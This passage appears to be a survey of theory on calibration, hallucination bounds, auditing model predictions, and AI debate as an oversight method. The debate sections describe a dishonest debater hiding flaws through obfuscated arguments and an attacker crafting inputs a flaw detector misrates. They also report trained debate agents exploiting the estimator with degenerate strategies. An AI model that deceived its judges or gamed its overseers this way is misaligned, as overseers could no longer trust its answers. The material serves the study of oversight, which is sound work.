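For a person whose birthday the model has never read, no method can separate the true date from the 364 others, so m is close to 1/2 and the error rate close to 1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how often such unfamiliar cases arise. For N training examples of birthdays, with probability at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ (share that appear once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

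If 20 percent appear once and δ is zero, the bound is about 0.08 for a million examples and 0.18 for a hundred million.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but if the training text always gives a date and such people make up 20 percent of the questions, its δ would be about 0.2. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that errors follow from calibration in base models, not that every language model must make them. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines never states a falsehood, but it is a poor model of the training text.

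### Objections to the rescaling argument

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gives every plausible document the same probability has δ = 0 even though it has learned nothing.

The argument also assumes that the model can do the rescaling. A network that writes one token at a time would have to predict, before finishing a document, whether the document's total probability will exceed 1/|E|. Models fail at this kind of prediction when they reason before answering, and the paper does not prove that ordinary networks can make it.

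A low loss alone doesn't ensure calibration over long texts either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) cites a result that a small gap in cross-entropy may, in the worst case, give little control over long generations. If a model's loss is 0.001 per token above the minimum, the earlier bound on a distinguisher's advantage reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens and so rules nothing out. The rescaling argument assumes instead that no simple correction remains.

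We can apply the bound to one kind of question, such as birthdays, only if δ is small on those questions. If birthday questions make up 1 percent of documents, a model could decline to answer all of them, and so invent no birthdays, and still have an overall δ of 0.01.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the 2023 bounds has an error term that grows with the number of training documents, so the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. The paper then proves a stronger result on when hallucination must occur. The theory leaves many familiar errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to make arithmetic mistakes or to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, as references to books and articles often do.

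### Calibration by topic and difficulty

Base models in the Apple experiments were calibrated on each question set separately, which is somewhat stronger than calibration on a mixture of all four. An auditor that uses only the question set and the confidence would therefore find little error. SimpleQA is a useful case because its creators selected questions that were difficult for other models, which could easily have exposed overconfidence.

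By the same theory, a model that can predict its own answers and recognize which group a question belongs to should be calibrated in each group. This should apply to easily recognized topics within a question set, but the team reported results only for whole sets. In those results, overconfidence on history questions, for example, could cancel underconfidence on geography questions.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such cancellation on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A predictor corrected only by topic gave some responses to computer security questions a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. Within that group, the confidence was too high for some kinds of written reasoning and too low for others. Correcting for the reasoning groups lowered the squared error on held-out responses more than correcting for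 topic alone. The experiment shows that an auditor with access to the reasoning can find errors that cancel within a topic, but it doesn't directly test a base model's own probabilities, because the confidences came from a separate predictor of whether a response is right.

There is still little evidence of this kind for language models, partly because collecting it takes many questions. Dividing 10,000 questions evenly among 50 topics and ten ranges of confidence leaves 20 in each cell. At an accuracy of 70 percent, the result in a cell would typically vary by about 10 percentage points by chance. Detecting an error of 5 points at two standard deviations would take about 340 questions per cell, or 170,000 in total. Sampling 50 answers to each question would require 8.5 million answers for one model.

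## What the results mean for a limited checker of model outputs

People who rely on a large model often can't verify its answers one by one, and the theorems suggest that they may not have to. If pretraining brings a model close to the lowest loss for its size, and a slightly larger model would do little better, then a checker much smaller than the model should find no systematic error in its predictions. If the checker could find one, a slightly larger model could correct it and lower the loss.

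On this hopeful reading, training has already made every correction that a small checker could suggest. Nobody can confirm the two conditions for a real model, because the training gap can be large and hidden, as the parity example showed, and later training on a reward can undo calibration. Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee only bounds average errors over the training distribution, measured against the training labels, for checkers with a particular kind of access to the model.

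Suppose a model reads a program and predicts whether it has a security flaw. Its developer trained it on programs that human reviewers had examined, each labeled 1 if the reviewers reported a flaw.

### Averages and single cases

Suppose the model gives each of 100 programs a 4 percent chance of a flaw, and four of them have one. If no small network can tell from the code which four, the predictions pass every test in the class. Yet the model is off by 0.96 on each flawed program. A user who wants to run one of the programs learns only that 4 percent are flawed among those a small checker can't tell apart from it. As the refined bound for small groups showed, predictions can also be far off for very rare kinds of program, even if a small checker could recognize them.

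Dwork and colleagues point out that more information about each case can expose errors that no efficient checker could find before. If someone runs the 100 programs and records what they do, a small checker may be able to identify the four flawed ones from the logs. The developer can then add the logs to the input and continue correcting the same model. If each new error has a correlation of at least 0.1, the developer can make at most 100 corrections, because each one lowers the squared loss by at least 0.01.

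### Labels and truth

The ground truth f* is the probability of the label, and labels can be wrong. If the reviewers overlook half of all flaws of a certain kind and never report one by mistake, the predictor with the lowest loss underestimates the rate of these flaws by half. A checker who compares its predictions with the reviewers' reports won't find this error, so she needs better labels, for example from attempts to exploit the programs.

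Language models learn from text that isn't labeled true or false. Suppose 70 percent of the documents that discuss a popular myth present it as fact. A model that matches these documents perfectly will also present it as fact 70 percent of the time. A distinguisher that flags texts presenting the myth as fact will flag 70 percent of the model's texts and 70 percent of the real ones, so its advantage is zero. Cao and Vempala's theorem limits the difference between the two rates, but both can be high.

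The model may still have learned which kinds of document are reliable. If medical textbooks reject the myth, the model should reject it after a passage in the style of a medical textbook. But a user who wants the truth has to know which documents to imitate, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

### Changed and chosen inputs

People may use a predictor on a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on. Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case x is in the new population than in the old one, and let W be the largest value of w. Assume that each case has the same probability of label 1 as before. An auditor c then has the same correlation with the error in the new population as w·c has in the old one. If a small network can compute w·c, the argument behind the refined bound for small groups limits this correlation to

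√(W(α + ε)).

For example, if programs in a rare language made up 1 percent of the training data but make up all of the new cases, W is 100. With α + ε = 0.0001, the average error can be as large as 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the old population. If the probabilities themselves change, such as when someone discovers a new kind of attack, the bound no longer applies.

An attacker can make W very large. They could keep writing malicious programs until the model gives one only a 4 percent chance of a flaw, then submit many copies of it. Perhaps 4 percent of the training programs with this rating were flawed, as the model predicted, but its prediction is off by 0.96 on every copy. A developer can cause the same problem by training a second model to write programs that the first one rates as safe, because this training may lead the second model to write flawed programs that the first one misjudges.

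The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. To handle changing inputs, the institute proposes to keep training the system on the inputs it receives in use. The system can still make mistakes before the next update, so the proposal is limited to settings where a few bad decisions do little damage.

### Four levels of access

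The guarantee also depends on the checker's access to the model. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and prove for each that a predictor of limited size can pass the tests, however complicated the true probabilities are. In the table, s is the size of the distinguisher, q is the number of queries it makes to the predictor, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and ε is the largest advantage allowed.

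| Access | What the distinguisher receives | Corresponding condition | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A case and its outcome | Multiaccuracy | On the order of s/ε² |
| Sample | Also the prediction for that case | Multicalibration | On the order of s/ε² |
| Oracle | Predictions for any cases it chooses | None in general use | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code | The predictor's full code | None in general use | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

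The last bound is for distinguishers whose size is polynomial in d and in the length of the code.

On this scale, the auditors in the network theorem have sample access, and the distinguishers in Cao and Vempala's theorem have none.

Under sample access, a checker may first study the model for as long as she likes, query it and read its code, and then choose the k-node auditor most likely to expose it. The network theorem covers her choice because it bounds all k-node auditors at once. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the distinguisher can store a limited amount of information from its earlier study. Oracle access is more powerful because it lets the checker choose queries that depend on the case at hand.

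A checker can, for example, find errors by comparing a model's ratings of opposite claims. Suppose a model rates pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true. In half of the pairs, it gives both claims a probability of 0.6. In the rest, it gives one claim 0.6 and the other 0.2, and the claim rated 0.6 is true 80 percent of the time. Overall, 60 percent of the claims rated 0.6 are true, and so are 20 percent of those rated 0.2. If small networks can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, a checker who sees only one claim and its rating finds no error. But she can also ask the model to rate the opposite claim. A claim rated 0.6 is true half the time if its opposite is also rated 0.6, and 80 percent of the time if its opposite is rated 0.2. An auditor that uses both ratings has a correlation of 0.1 with the error.

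The proof of the network theorem gives a much weaker result for such an auditor. The corrected network needs a second copy of f to answer the auditor's one question, so the correction roughly doubles the network instead of adding k + 2 nodes. We can repeat the counting argument with a list of network sizes, each about twice the one before. For a tolerance of 0.1, it shows only that at least one of the first 25 sizes works, and the last of these is about 17 million times the first. For a tolerance of 0.01, the list has 2,500 sizes.

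Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that a requirement of this kind is unavoidable. Their proof uses the problem of counting cliques. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a group of k people who all know each other, and researchers believe that the time needed to count k-cliques grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. But someone who can already count cliques of k − 1 people can easily count k-cliques by counting the smaller cliques among each person's acquaintances, adding up the n results and dividing by k.

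In the proof, the cases are networks of people, and each label is a yes-or-no fact derived from the number of cliques of a certain size. Each size has its own distinguisher. The one for 10-cliques queries the predictor about 9-cliques, works out the correct label from the answers and compares it with the outcome. It can do this quickly, even though counting 10-cliques from scratch would take far longer. Another technique lets it tolerate occasional wrong answers. A predictor that satisfies all the distinguishers must therefore be right about 3-cliques, then about 4-cliques, and so on up to the largest size, so it has to solve a much harder problem than any single distinguisher could. Dwork and colleagues also prove a hardness result from a weaker assumption, but for a much smaller advantage and a population that may take exponential time to sample.

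The hopeful reading therefore can't extend to every small checker that can query the model. In some populations, each model of practical size will fail one of these checkers, however well its developer trains it. This is useful to an overseer, because querying the model about related cases can expose errors that she couldn't find from a record of past predictions. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools, such as those used by US courts, should at least be able to query the tools.

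All the bounds so far are for one case at a time, but a checker who examines m cases together can have up to about m times the advantage. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore doesn't rule out that she could reliably detect a difference from 100 cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

AI debate is a proposal for judging answers that are too complex for a human to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking it into smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. For example, a debater could claim that a large number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. A quick test may show that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains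 a factor may be infeasible.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with such arguments. Three more authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version. The prover, Alice, answers a question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes. Each round then proceeds as follows:

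1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the possible answers to the subclaims.
3. The protocol draws answers from this distribution and works out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability differs from the result in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
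4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the drawn answers. If Alice's verdict is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", her reward is her verdict times the error in Bob's prediction (the human's answer minus Bob's probability). This has the same form as c(x, f(x))·(y − f(x)), with Alice as an auditor who sees Bob's prediction. Bob receives the negative of her reward, so he does best when she can't find a systematic error in his probabilities.

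Suppose Alice claims that a program has no flaws and splits it into ten parts. One part has a flaw, but neither player can locate it. In earlier forms of debate, Bob would have to choose the flawed part, and he would usually miss it. Now he can say that exactly one part is flawed and that each part is equally likely to be the flawed one, so every part has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If Alice says this estimate is "too low" and a human judges the part she picks, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average reward of zero.

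But Bob could give the same answer if all ten parts were sound. He would then be wrong about the whole program while being off by only 0.1 on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρe probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an e probability of being wrong. For the ten-part program ρ is 10, since a 10 percent chance of error in each part can make the conclusion wrong every time.

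Evidence is more stable when it doesn't depend on any single item. Suppose the claim is that most of nine studies support a treatment, and six of them do. Two of those six would have to be wrong to change the majority. If Bob always doubts two of the six, chosen at random, he is wrong about the majority every time and about each of the six a third of the time, so ρ is 3.

Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's error is exposed. If she has a stable argument of depth d and can answer all its subclaims, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers only a share a of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. This upper bound holds even if the argument is unstable, so instability can make an honest Alice lose the debate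 but can't stop such a Bob from limiting a dishonest Alice's average reward.

However, Bob may need a lot of computation. If every step resembles the nine studies and the depth is five, an honest Alice can earn 1/729 on average. η must be below about 0.00014 for her to lose by answering a tenth of the questions wrongly. Ignoring constants, the bound on Bob's size is then about 10^18 times the length of a question in bits, and he may consult Alice at each step of his computation.

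### Whether pretraining would supply the estimator

The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses the same kind of repeated correction as the earlier algorithms, and its auditors are tests that consult Alice. But nobody can run this procedure, because every step requires the true answers to the subclaims. Debate training therefore has to find a suitable Bob through rewards.

The theorems covered so far don't support the hope that pretraining produces such a Bob without debate, even though it already minimizes a proper loss. Pretraining would have to make the model predict whether a subclaim is true, and not only what people write about it. Alice also chooses the subclaims and may choose ones that are rare or absent in the training text. The network theorem also requires Bob to be much larger than any test that consults Alice, but if both are copies of the same pretrained model, Alice alone is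 as large as he is. Finally, Bob needs a joint distribution over the subclaims, and good separate predictions for each one don't determine how their errors are related.

UK AISI's sketch likewise uses pretraining only as a starting point and then trains the model through debate. It assumes that this training reaches an approximate equilibrium and that neither player avoids good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. The institute doesn't yet know how to guarantee the second assumption. The players' order also matters in the equilibrium because the proof constructs Bob for a fixed Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

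The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet, even at equilibrium. With the factor of 729 from the example, the theorem can guarantee correct answers to more than 90 percent of questions if Alice has stable arguments that she fully understands for all but about 3 in 100,000 questions.

The protocol also inherits errors in human judgement. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner suspected that if people always found claims with a positive tone more probable, Alice could exploit the bias by choosing how to word the subclaims. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said it could make even examining every subclaim in full unsafe, without any of the shortcuts that debate introduces. Another commenter asked about a flaw that Alice can find and Bob can't. Irving answered that the setting assumes both have similar abilities,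 and that a much stronger Alice could win with arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### Barnes's objections and later work

Beth Barnes praised the formal work in the same discussion but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. She wrote that it was always possible to reject every argument that might hide a flaw, and that the difficulty was accepting honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. She also considered stability a strong requirement because it rules out arguments where errors accumulate, such as proofs where every step must be correct.

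Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Or a better protocol might recognize when the debaters understand an argument well enough to quickly find any flaw in it. Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to reveal the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds, since it confines the problem to honest arguments that Bob can wrongly defeat. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way.

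How often stable arguments exist is still unknown. The 2025 version of the theory obtained them by majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. If three independent sources are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is right 97 percent of the time, but if all three copied the same report, the majority is right only 90 percent of the time. An informal post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, develops this objection, though its author notes that no specialist has checked it.

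*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems as the corrected theorem. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob then either picks a subclaim to examine further or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one by picking from her list at random. If she lists only 50 of 99 papers as supportive, he can object that a single error would reverse the result.

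This Bob doesn't have to estimate the truth of any subclaim. With 99 subclaims at each step, a depth of five and ρ = 4, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level, but Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie in one debate. Repeating the debate makes detection very likely. The guarantee holds for every individual question. In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that averaging over questions was necessary.

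So for stable arguments, a checker doesn't need an estimator whose probabilities pass Alice's tests. Unstable arguments are still a problem, as Barnes had objected. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed claim, where ρ comes from the most stable argument available. If a single error can overturn every step of even the best argument, as in a long proof, debate saves few or no queries compared with checking every claim. To do better, a protocol would have to use additional structure in how people judge claims.

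The new protocol also gives each player a strategy that works whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Training was a problem for the original version. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games, and the agents settled on degenerate strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training doesn't reliably find the honest equilibrium, even when the rules reward it.
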